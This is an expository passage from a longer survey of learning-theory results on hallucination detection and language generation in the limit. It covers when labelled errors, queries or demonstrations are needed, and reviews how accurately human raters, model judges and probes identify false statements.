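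Converting a detector into a learner is less obvious. The learner has to work out which candidate is the target. Checking the candidates against the examples removes those that lack some true statement, but not those that contain all of *K* plus false statements. Karbasi and colleagues therefore treat each remaining candidate as a language model's output and run the detector on it. If the candidate contains false statements, the detector must eventually report that it hallucinates.

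At step *t* the learner therefore considers the first *t* candidates and keeps those that fit all the examples and that the detector currently passes as free of hallucination. It names the first one left on the list. Take the multiples again, with the even numbers as the target:

| Candidate | Does it fit the examples? | Detector's eventual verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers | Always | Hallucinates | Removed by the detector |
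| Multiples of 2 | Always | Does not hallucinate | Named |
| Multiples of 3 | Not once 2 has appeared | Hallucinates | Removed by the examples |
| Multiples of 4 | Not once 2 has appeared | Does not hallucinate | Removed by the examples |

The learner needs both tests because the detector alone would accept the multiples of 4. All of them are even, so a model that wrote only these would never hallucinate. In general, only finitely many candidates precede the target, and each eventually fails at least one test. The target passes both from some step on, so the learner eventually names it and never changes its answer.

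Karbasi and colleagues use this same collection of multiples as their introductory example, and remark that no hallucination detector exists for it. The remark, which is still in the revised version of June 2025, appears to be mistaken. The greatest common divisor identifies the target, so a detector must exist by their own theorem. It can check whether the model's outputs are multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far. With the even numbers as the target, they consider one model that outputs the multiples of 4 and another that outputs the multiples of 3. The detector eventually passes the first model and catches the second, at the latest when it checks the number 3. The error affects only the example, not the theorem.

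### An example where correct examples are not enough

No detector works for the collection made up of the set of all numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one number. If the model outputs every number, the right verdict is "does not hallucinate" when all the numbers are true and "hallucinates" when one is false.

The adversary withholds the smallest number that the detector has not yet seen and presents the other numbers in order until the detector outputs "hallucinates". It then reveals the withheld number, which proves that this number was true all along, and starts again with the smallest number still unseen.

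Consider a detector with a reasonable rule, which outputs "hallucinates" as soon as three numbers larger than the smallest unseen one have appeared:

| Step | Number presented | Number withheld | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Does not hallucinate |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Does not hallucinate |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Hallucinates |
| 4 | 1 | None | Does not hallucinate |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Does not hallucinate |
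| 6 | 7 | 5 | Does not hallucinate |
| 7 | 8 | 5 | Hallucinates |
| 8 | 5 | None | Does not hallucinate |

The pattern repeats forever. Every number eventually appears, so the full stream is a valid text for the set of all numbers, and the correct verdict was "does not hallucinate" at every step. Yet the detector is wrong at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on.

The detector could wait for a thousand larger numbers before it outputs "hallucinates", or for one more in each round than in the last, but this would only make the rounds longer, and it would still be wrong infinitely often. If it never output "hallucinates" while the adversary was withholding 5, the stream would never contain 5 and would be a valid text for all numbers except 5. The model outputs 5, so the detector would then be wrong at every later step.

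The adversary must fix its stream in advance, but this does not protect the detector, because the detector is an algorithm and the adversary can calculate its verdicts beforehand. Randomly ordered examples do not solve the problem in general either. Karbasi and colleagues state that techniques from related work extend their results to data drawn at random. If the detector doesn't know how rare the rarest true statements are, it can't tell whether a number that has not appeared after a million draws is false or merely uncommon.

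The example also shows how much the result depends on asking for a single verdict about infinitely many statements. A detector judging one statement can call it false until it appears in the text. This rule is eventually right without any labels, because every true statement appears at some point and no false one does. The same rule works for a model with finitely many outputs if the detector reports hallucination until all of them have appeared. It is of little use in practice, since it rejects every true statement that is new to the detector. Still, the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers everything an arbitrary model might write, but not correct judgments of individual answers in the limit.

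Many facts also have more structure than the numbers in this example. A person has only one birthday, so a text that gives the true date implicitly marks the other 364 as false. If every candidate world assigns exactly one date to every person, no candidate can be a proper subset of another, so Angluin's condition holds and correct examples are enough for detection in the limit. This argument applies to questions with a single right answer, but not to open-ended lists such as references, court cases or side effects of a drug, where one true item does not exclude another. It also requires the text to give everyone's birthday eventually, so it does not help with the birthdays in the previous section, which a finite corpus mentions once or not at all.

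### What a label adds

Now suppose that the stream is an informant, which labels every number as true or false. The detector can output "does not hallucinate" until it sees a number that the model outputs and that is labelled false, and "hallucinates" from then on. If 5 is the one false number, the detector is right once 5 appears, and if all the numbers are true, it is right from the beginning. The adversary can no longer exploit a missing number, because it has to present 5 at some point whether or not 5 is true.

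Karbasi and colleagues prove that the same approach works for every countable collection. If *G* contains a false statement, that statement appears in the labelled stream after finitely many steps, and the detector finds that the model outputs it. If *G* contains only true statements, the detector never finds a false statement in it.

The printed proof has a small error. Its test compares each statement's label with whether the model outputs that statement and reports a hallucination at any mismatch, even when the model has only left out a true statement. For example, if every number counts as a true statement and the model outputs only even numbers, the number 1 is labelled "true" but never output, so the test wrongly reports a hallucination. Checking only the statements labelled "false" fixes the proof, and the theorem holds.

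Labelled errors make detection possible where correct examples alone do not, because "this model never writes anything false" is a claim about all of the model's outputs. A single counterexample refutes it, and the labelled errors include one if any exists. Correct examples can only confirm outputs one at a time, and that process never finishes if the set of outputs is infinite.

With the repair, the detector uses neither the statements labelled "true" nor the list of candidate languages, so it would work equally well with an uncountable collection of languages or none at all. Gold's learner needs its list because it has to infer, from the labels so far, a language that also covers strings it has not seen. The detector only checks, once a statement is labelled, whether the model outputs that statement. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that labels on some statements will help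 with others, and this kind of generalization matters most when training a model on a limited number of labels.

### From the theorem to feedback in practice

Karbasi and colleagues write that these theorems give theoretical support to feedback-based methods such as RLHF and help explain why these methods have proved indispensable. The support is weaker than they suggest, because the theorem about labels assumes more than any feedback programme can provide.

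Most importantly, the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually receives a label. A developer can pay for labels on thousands or perhaps millions of statements, but a model can write far more. The theorem also guarantees nothing at any finite stage. In the example above, the adversary can delay the label on 5 until after the millionth or billionth step, and until then the detector wrongly passes the model. Even if a model never hallucinates, the detector can never certify this. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, describes such evidence as one-sided, since wrong hypotheses eventually fail but nothing ever confirms the right one. Zhao also gives the example of program testing, where a failed test reveals a bug but no number of passed tests can rule out others.

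Karbasi and colleagues' proof requires only that the labels be correct, so they could come from a person, a database lookup or a proof checker, although the paper refers to expert-labelled feedback and calls the role of human feedback critical. The paper links its results to RLHF and other methods that use negative examples, but the two works it cites for this link are about formal mathematics, where a proof checker can supply the labels without human judgement.

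For collections without tell-tales, the labels must contain information that the correct examples do not supply. If a program could compute correct labels for every statement from the correct examples alone, combining it with the detector would produce a detector that needs only correct examples, which the negative theorem shows is impossible for such collections. A model that grades its own answers using only the same correct text therefore cannot replace the labels in the general case. An automated grader that searches a database or runs a calculation has an advantage because it adds information that was not in the text. On this reading, the theorem is a reason to prefer outside evidence to self-assessment, whether people or machines provide that evidence.

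RLHF also differs from the game because it changes the model, whereas the theorem concerns a detector that judges a fixed one. Its human labels are usually comparisons, which do not establish that either answer is false. Labellers may also be wrong, and a single true output marked as false would permanently change the simple detector's verdict to "hallucinates". Karbasi and colleagues' claim about RLHF is therefore a fairly loose interpretation of their theorem. It would be more accurate to take the theorem as showing that labelled errors can provide information that no number of correct examples can.

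The negative theorem assumes clean data and unlimited computation, which, as Karbasi and colleagues point out, make the detector's task easier than it is in reality. But it also makes the task harder by letting an adversary choose the order of the examples and by allowing the detector no errors after some point. A practical detector can be useful if it catches most false statements, and the proof does not show that this requires labels. How well existing detectors work, with or without labels, has to be measured. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a weaker goal, in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold.

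Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists used Gold's theorem in a debate about how children learn language. They argued that if children learn without being told which sentences are wrong, some innate ability must prevent them from settling on a language that is too large. Johnson notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. Likewise, the result about hallucination detection covers arbitrary lists of languages, so it may not apply to a particular learner that faces a much more orderly set of possibilities.

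Nobody has established whether Angluin's condition holds for real collections of facts. It holds for birthdays if every person has exactly one and the text eventually gives them all. It fails for references if the candidate worlds include one in which every reference on an infinite list is real and others in which just one is invented. Language models make both kinds of statement, often in the same answer. Even where labels are necessary in principle, Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many would be enough for a useful detector, and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong.

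## How much labelled feedback is needed, and in what form

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator eventually stops producing falsehoods, but it does so by limiting its output to smaller and smaller sets of true statements. For most collections of candidate languages, no algorithm can avoid this loss unless the learner also receives examples of errors labelled as such.

### Writing everything true and nothing false

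*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a learner that outputs a set of statements after each example. The set must eventually contain every true statement that the learner has not yet seen, and nothing else. Leaving out any of these true statements is a loss of breadth.

They prove that correct examples alone make this possible only for collections that a learner can identify from such examples, the same condition that Karbasi and colleagues found for detecting hallucinations. A model with both properties would supply labelled errors, because any statement that is neither among the examples nor among the model's possible outputs must be false. A learner could use these errors to test every candidate language and identify the target, which is impossible for most collections. The proof covers models that write one token at a time, as today's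 language models do. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) later extended the result to all generators.

Requiring a generator to produce every true statement is strict, and relaxing this requirement slightly sometimes helps. In the earlier collection, which contains the set of all numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one number, a generator can output every unseen number except the smallest. Its output eventually becomes exactly right if one number is false, and withholds only one number if all are true.

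In other collections the loss is much larger. Suppose the candidates are the set of all numbers and, for each *n*, the set containing 1 to *n* and every even number. An adversary presents 1, 2, 3 and so on until the generator's output set contains infinitely many odd numbers, then switches to even numbers only. The odd outputs may now be false, so the generator has to withdraw them. The adversary then presents the odd numbers it skipped and starts again. A generator that outputs only even numbers never errs, but it misses half of the true numbers if every number is true.

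Kalavasis and colleagues give the exact condition under which a generator can make only finitely many omissions, and even the regular languages do not meet it. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use a definition that also counts what the generator wrote earlier. If the examples stop at some late point, those examples and everything the generator has written or would go on to write must together cover the whole target. They too found a countable collection of regular languages for which no algorithm succeeds.

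Labelled errors remove the trade-off for every countable collection of languages. If every string in the stream comes with a label, Gold's learner eventually identifies the target language, and a generator can then output all of its unseen strings. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that when the labelled examples arrive at random, the probability of failure falls exponentially with their number. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer cannot use the theorem to calculate how many labels to buy.

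### Partial breadth and tolerated errors

A generator can also aim to write a substantial share of the true statements, where the share is measured with the statements in a fixed order. Kleinberg and Wei showed that for every countable collection, a generator can reach one half with only finitely many mistakes and without labelled errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the generator may not repeat its examples and the examples can make up the other half.

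Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, asked what changes if the generator may keep making mistakes forever. They measure the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which the output is wrong. Allowing endless mistakes does not change whether a generator can handle a countable collection, since finitely many mistakes are enough there. It does make a difference for uncountable collections, whose members cannot be put on a numbered list. For every rate above zero, some collection allows generation at that rate but no lower. Even mistakes so rare that their long-run share is zero make some otherwise impossible collections possible. But for one of their collections, the share of the truth that a generator can guarantee to cover stays at zero however many mistakes it may make.

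A generator can artificially lower its hallucination rate by repeating one true statement many times between false ones. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove that a similar hierarchy holds for generators that never repeat themselves.

Whether there are countably many possible worlds depends on how one models facts. If each of infinitely many references could be real or invented independently of the rest, there are uncountably many. If one assumes that some computer program could in principle tell real references from invented ones, there are only countably many, because one can list all programs.

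### Asking whether a statement is valid

So far the learner could not choose which statements receive labels. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a follow-up to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper of the same main title, let it ask whether a particular string belongs to the target. They prove that if a learner can generate from a collection of languages using finitely many such questions, it can also do so without them.

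One way to see this is to let the learner guess the answers. It treats a statement as false until it appears among the examples, and reruns its whole calculation at every step. Every true statement it asks about eventually appears, so if it asks finitely many questions, all its guesses are right from some point on.

Unlimited questions do let a learner succeed where correct examples alone are not enough. Two groups of candidates illustrate this. Each candidate in group A contains all negative whole numbers and any selection of the others. Each candidate in group B contains every whole number from some point upwards and any selection of the others. Either group is easy on its own, since the learner can write −1, −2, −3 and so on for group A, or 0, 1, 2 and so on for group B. Bai and colleagues prove that no learner can handle both groups together from correct examples alone. A learner that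 can also ask one question per step can handle both by asking whether −1, −2, −3 and so on are in the target. It writes negative numbers as long as every answer is yes. If an answer is no, the target is not in group A, and the learner switches to 0, 1, 2 and so on.

This separation arises only for uncountable collections, because a learner can generate from any countable one without asking questions. It also concerns what is possible with unlimited time, and a few answers may save a lot of time even when they aren't strictly needed. Suppose the true statements are the numbers from 1 to some unknown *d*, plus either all even negative numbers or all odd ones. If the examples begin with 1 to *d*, the learner has no safe new statement to write until a negative number appears, which could take a million examples or more. Asking whether −2 is true would immediately tell it which negative numbers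 are safe. Charikar and Pabbaraju characterise exactly when a learner that can ask questions succeeds after a fixed number of examples, whatever the target and the order of the examples. They also show that some collections allow this only with questions.

Questions also help when the goal is full breadth. Bai and colleagues show that a learner with unlimited questions can identify the target in any countable collection.

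### Counting the questions

Bounding the number of questions requires accepting a small error rate. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) give the learner random correct examples and an "invalidity oracle", which answers whether a string the learner chooses is clearly invalid. The oracle could be a crowd worker, or a LaTeX compiler that rejects formulas with mismatched braces.

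A corpus of mathematics papers and poems by four-year-olds illustrates the need for labelled feedback. A model trained on it might imitate the style of the papers without producing valid proofs. If invalid text is heavily penalized, the model should write poems instead, but it cannot learn from correct examples alone that its proofs fail.

The learner starts with a class of possible models. It tries to fit the correct examples almost as well as the best model in the class that never produces invalid text, and may itself produce invalid text only with a small probability. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of questions suffices if the learner may return a model from outside the class. For a finite class, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Their algorithm repeatedly requires finding the model that best fits the correct examples among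 those that give zero probability to known errors.

A learner that must return a model from the class can need exponentially many questions. In a simplified case, every model in the class writes 0 half the time and one fixed number between 1 and a million the other half. The correct examples are all 0, and only one of the million other numbers is valid. The learner has to search for that number, which takes about half a million questions on average. If it could return a model outside the class, it could choose one that always writes 0.

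The formal proof uses *d* yes-or-no features, *d*/3 of which form a hidden set. A combination of at least *d*/6 features is invalid unless all are in the hidden set. Each model picks some features and includes each of these in its output with probability one half. The correct examples show only single features, so they don't help identify the hidden set. Each question rules out at most one of about e^(*d*/216) possible hidden sets. With 10,000 features, the learner would need more than 10¹⁹ questions for an even chance of finding the right one.

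Checking a finished model takes far fewer labels than searching for a better one when the permitted models are badly suited to the task. If more than 1% of a model's outputs are invalid, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance or more of containing at least one invalid output. Developers can sometimes avoid the search by changing the system, for instance by adding a filter to the model.

### Pairs with and without a direction

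Feedback can give less information than a true-or-false label for each statement. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, but is not told which one. From the pairs {*x*, *y*} and {*y*, *z*}, it can infer that *x* and *z* are either both true or both false. If such pairs connect a group of statements, checking one statement is enough to determine whether each of the others is true.

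Without that check, learning can be impossible when pairs don't show which item is correct. Suppose that either all even numbers are true and all odd ones false, or the reverse. One correct example would decide between the two, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both, however many the learner sees. Li and colleagues show that, with error-free data, a learner can identify strictly fewer countable collections from such pairs than from correct examples.

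An ordinary preference pair records which of two answers a labeller preferred. If only the preferred answer is true, the pair amounts to a correct example and a labelled error. Ordinary preference data do not guarantee that exactly one answer is true, but developers can ensure this by keeping only pairs in which a reliable check has found one answer right and the other wrong.

One advantage of pairs without a direction is that a learner can tolerate some wrong data. Suppose that exactly one number is false. Every correct pair then contains it, so the learner can count, for each number, the pairs that leave it out. Only the false number's count stops growing, so the learner eventually finds it despite any finite number of wrong pairs. With a list of supposedly correct examples, a single error can add the false number. The list may then contain every number, which makes it equally compatible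 with every candidate.

This robustness disappears if the permitted number of wrong pairs grows without limit. Li and colleagues prove that any two candidates can then become indistinguishable, even if that number grows as slowly as log log *n* after *n* pairs, which is only about three wrong pairs in the first billion.

### How much damage a wrong example does

Generation from correct examples can be even more fragile. No learner can handle groups A and B together, but suppose the word "red" is added to every candidate in group A and "blue" to every candidate in group B. The learner can then wait until one of the words appears and use the method for that group. An adversary that may insert one wrong example can show both words, and one that may omit one correct example can show neither. Either way, the learner can't tell which group it faces, and the problem is impossible again. Bai and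 colleagues prove more generally that for every number *i*, there is a collection for which generation is possible with *i* wrong examples but not with *i* + 1, and that the same holds for omissions.

Such collections have to be uncountable. Li and Zhang (2026) report in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* that Raman and Raman had already shown that a learner can generate from every countable collection despite any finite number of wrong examples. Li and Zhang also consider a stricter goal, in which the learner must succeed after a number of examples that does not depend on their order. Under this goal too, one wrong example makes it impossible to generate from some uncountable collections, but any finite number of further wrong examples rules out no additional collections.

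Li and Zhang cite a result by Mehrotra and colleagues that generation remains possible for all countable collections only if the share of wrong examples tends to zero. Real data contain errors at a persistent rate, and a corpus or labelling project with a steady 2% of errors would not meet this condition.

The condition assumes an adversary who places the errors where they do the most harm. If labellers err independently and are usually right, a developer can ask several of them and take the majority answer. Majority voting does not help with misconceptions that most labellers share.

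### When correct demonstrations are enough

Much of the case for labelled errors depends on requiring a model to produce a broad range of correct outputs. A system that answers questions often needs only one good answer to each. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that correct demonstrations can be enough in that setting, if there are not too many possible rules for what counts as correct. The learner is given the list of possible rules but not told which one is true. It is trained on a correct answer to each question, with no labelled errors and no feedback on its own answers.

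Fitting the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, as ordinary fine-tuning does, can fail even with only two possible rules. Suppose the strict rule accepts only the answer 0, while the lenient rule accepts both 0 and 1. If the strict rule is true, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both rules, so the fitted model may follow the lenient rule and answer 1 on a new question. A safer learner answers 0, which is correct whichever rule is true.

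Restricting the model to one policy per rule does not solve the problem. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question and a false rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that common answer, and each policy chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts. The policy for the false rule gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/101 for the true rule's policy, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The resulting model is right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

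Joshi and colleagues' algorithm gives every rule a weight of 1 and always chooses the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight. After each demonstration it removes the rules that reject the demonstrated answer. Among the remaining rules, it doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer. The total weight never grows. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the removed weight is at least as large as the added weight. The true rule, meanwhile, doubles in weight at every mistake. If the list contains |*R*| rules and the learner makes *M* mistakes, then

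$$2^M\le |R|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le \log_2|R|.$$

With 1,024 possible rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes over any number of questions. A simple majority vote among the rules that fit the data could make up to 1,023 mistakes.

The result is strongest where a compact rule covers many questions, as in arithmetic. For birthdays, the bound grows with every new person, because each has 365 possible dates and so adds about 8.5 to log₂|*R*|. The bound is also large for realistic graders. Joshi and colleagues note that if the rule is a neural network with *N* 32-bit parameters, log₂|*R*| can be as high as 32*N*, so a billion parameters would allow up to 32 billion mistakes.

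In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) drop the further assumption that the demonstrations are good and study how many a learner needs to come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy. With one answer per question, the number can grow as 1/ε². If the learner may give two or more answers and only the best one counts, it grows as 1/ε. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator picks the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point with a single answer, the learner has to detect this slight bias, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. With two answers, it can give both. Someone still has to pick out the right one, so a user who can't check the answers gains little.

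A grader has a harder task than an answerer because it must judge statements it did not choose. Suppose each statement has two numerical features and, when plotted, the true statements fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Given enough correct examples, a learner can achieve a small error rate by drawing the smallest such rectangle around them and labelling everything inside it true. If the true statements instead lie on one side of an unknown straight line, correct examples alone cannot guarantee a small error rate, but a mix of correct and incorrect examples can.

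This follows from a known theorem, which is the starting point of *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The learner can use the strategy of accepting only what every candidate that fits the examples accepts, and this works if and only if the intersections of candidates form a simple enough class. Upright rectangles meet this condition because their intersections are also upright rectangles, but the areas on one side of a line don't, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. The paper shows that a further condition must hold if the grader itself has to be one of the candidates. When the learner sees examples with both labels, requiring the grader to be a candidate doesn't change which classes it can learn.

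Whether a developer needs labelled errors therefore depends on the goal and on what the developer can assume about the facts. Demonstrations may be enough to teach a model one sound way to solve each equation of a certain type, but it may need labelled errors to judge other people's solutions, or to list every published paper on a subject without inventing any.

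## How accurately people and automated graders spot false statements

The theorems showing that labelled errors help mostly assume that the labels are correct. For example, Karbasi and colleagues' simple detector never recovers if a single true statement is labelled "false". Real labels come from crowdworkers, specialists, language models and probes (small classifiers that use a model's internal states to estimate a property, such as whether a statement is likely to be false), and all make mistakes.

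### Human raters

Researchers often assess labels by checking whether two people give the same one. Raw agreement is a poor guide when errors are rare, because two people who each mark a random 5% of answers as false agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

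In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had three annotators mark unsupported passages in more than 10,000 texts that Llama 2 13B had written from a source. Agreement between annotators, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue replies and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. These values are moderate, even though the task requires no outside facts. Summaries were probably the hardest because annotators had to compare them with a whole article.

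Checking facts about the world takes more effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts and to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Agreement, measured with a different statistic called AC1, was 0.94 for refusals to answer but only 0.64 for factual errors. The researchers also included some answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers marked these as factually wrong more often, even though they were no less true than the others. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

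In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told five models to answer in various styles, such as assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they did not. The crowdworkers did not see these instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves, to estimate the true error rates. After they excluded refusals, the shares with factual errors were:

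| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Of the three styles, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, and the most in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers' figures are rough because 300 answers across five styles leave only about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

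Lack of time may explain part of it. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair, which is hardly enough time to look up several facts.

Even with more expertise and stronger incentives, people misjudge many difficult claims. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check long research reports written by AI agents. Each specialist had published in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

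Four in five of these hidden claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have been 80% accurate. If any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching an error, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the errors, depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly.

The specialists did much better as auditors. They compared the existing verdict with a rival verdict from an AI agent, each with its evidence, instead of starting from scratch. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. The agents also improved from round to round, so the gain came from the combination of specialist and agent.

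### Language models as judges

Language models did poorly at spotting errors in early tests. Tyen and colleagues' *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found that models generally struggled to locate mistakes in a chain of reasoning, but could correct them once told where they were. Being told the location improved correction, not detection, although Karbasi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that human feedback improves detection.

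Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, tested 12 models on 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, which experts had labelled in an average of about six minutes each. The best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had very low recall (they caught only a small share of the errors), and every model did much worse than people. Majority voting did not help. It cannot be expected to help when recall is low, even if the detectors' mistakes are independent. For example, if three detectors each catch 30% of errors, a majority of them will catch only 22%.

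*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) later repeated Tyen and colleagues' test with models trained to reason at length before answering, and concluded that these models have begun to identify their own errors.

Five papers from 2026 compare model judges with people. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tested GPT-5-mini on TruthfulQA, a human-labelled benchmark of common misconceptions. *Beyond Case Law* checked a model judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* checked the judges of a system for analysing brain scans. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano audited GLM-5.1, whose labels they used to train a detector. *Unjamming Deferrals* compared GPT-5.4's ratings of a policy chatbot for students with human ratings.

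| Audit | Agreement with people | Direction of the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | 95.3% of 1,853 answers | Strict: failed 83 correct answers, passed 4 incorrect ones |
| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | 96% of 272 verdicts | Strict, by one grade at most |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% of answers | Strict: wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, wrongly passed 0.9% |
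| Fonseca and colleagues | 86.5% of 200 answers | Strict: wrongly failed 20, wrongly passed 7 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | κ = 0.40 for support in the source, 0.14 for correctness | Lenient on correctness: average 1.44 out of 2, against 1.24 from people |

The strict judges may have been applying their references too literally. One question in Fonseca and colleagues' data asked who had won a film festival's award for best director. The evidence identified the winner only as "the 'Barbie' director". Google's Gemma 4 answered "Greta Gerwig", and the judge labelled the answer a hallucination. The answer is true, so the label is defensible only if hallucination is defined by the source text. The legal judge similarly tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

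Judges can also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an automated examiner for a Polish legal qualification that overvalued style and length compared with human examiners and occasionally rated fatally flawed answers as nearly passing. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge's average score for support in the source was within 0.04 of the human average, but κ was only 0.40, so the two often scored individual answers differently. Matching averages are enough to compare two chatbots, but training needs correct labels on individual answers.

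How an audit is done also affects its result. Fonseca and colleagues' human annotator could not see the judge's labels. Half of the sampled answers were ones on which the judge had disagreed with a cruder automatic method, so the sample was probably harder than average. In the brain-scan audit, the checkers worked from the recorded verdicts, and people may find it easier to confirm a verdict than to reach the same one independently. *CLExEval* (2026) tests leniency more directly. It gives four judges only clinical answers that experts had already failed, along with the correct diagnosis, and counts how many they pass.

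Disagreement between people limits what any audit can show. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of made-up citations, a Llama 3.1 judge agreed with two human assessors (κ = 0.68 over 100 judgements) about as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.71).

Access to outside evidence also seems to affect accuracy, although these studies do not isolate its effect. The 95.3% agreement on TruthfulQA does not apply to the long answers in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, which GPT-5-mini labelled without references or a search. SAFE, an earlier fact-checker, splits an answer into atomic claims and compares each only with snippets from a web search. Huang and colleagues' checker uses the whole report as context, summarises the documents it finds and generates follow-up questions about them. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on their benchmark. The comparison may overstate its advantage,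 because the benchmark's labels had been revised in response to challenges from AI checkers.

### Repeated sampling and probes

A grader can also look for signs that a model is guessing, which doesn't require checking facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same person's birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Consistency methods treat such variation as a warning sign, but they miss falsehoods the model repeats every time, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

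Fonseca and colleagues compared several of these methods, using five extra samples per question. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions between samples averaged 0.78 on answers from OLMoE, a small open model, and 0.71 on answers from Gemma 4. Another method, Semantic Energy, scored 0.87 on OLMoE but only 0.48 on Gemma.

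Probes need only one answer, but they do need access to the model's internal states and labelled examples from which to learn. CH-Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the majority labels of their three annotators, then compared them on new texts with a fourth, expert annotator and with ChatGPT. They used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

| Grader | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
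|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Random guessing, tuned for F1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The score for random guessing is high on dialogue because 70% of the replies contained a hallucination. ChatGPT did worse than that.

The probe beat the expert, but it had an advantage in predicting the reference labels. These were the majority labels of three people who often disagreed, and on two of the three tasks the probe had learned from thousands of labels by the same people. The expert had access to the training labels and did a practice round, but was still one person judged against a majority. In marking the exact unsupported words, the expert tied with the best probe on restaurant descriptions and did slightly better on dialogue.

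The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Those trained on artificial errors scored 0.71 on real errors in restaurant descriptions, no better than random guessing.

Fonseca and colleagues trained their detector without human labels, using GLM-5.1 to label answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025. The detector uses signals from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. These signals include how evenly the model uses the sub-networks and how much their outputs differ. On news questions from early 2026 and four other question sets, the best version averaged an AUROC of 0.91 for Gemma and 0.88 for OLMoE.

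Even a detector that ranks answers well needs a suitable threshold for flagging them as false. With the threshold chosen on the training data, the same detector had an F1 of 0.80 on Gemma's answers to the new news questions, but only 0.41 to 0.64 on the other sets.

### When false statements are rare

In most of these tests, many of the items contain errors, often a quarter or more. A grader that does well on them can still raise mostly false alarms when it checks a model that makes fewer errors. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a grader is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. Among 1,000 claims, it catches 45 of the 50 false ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

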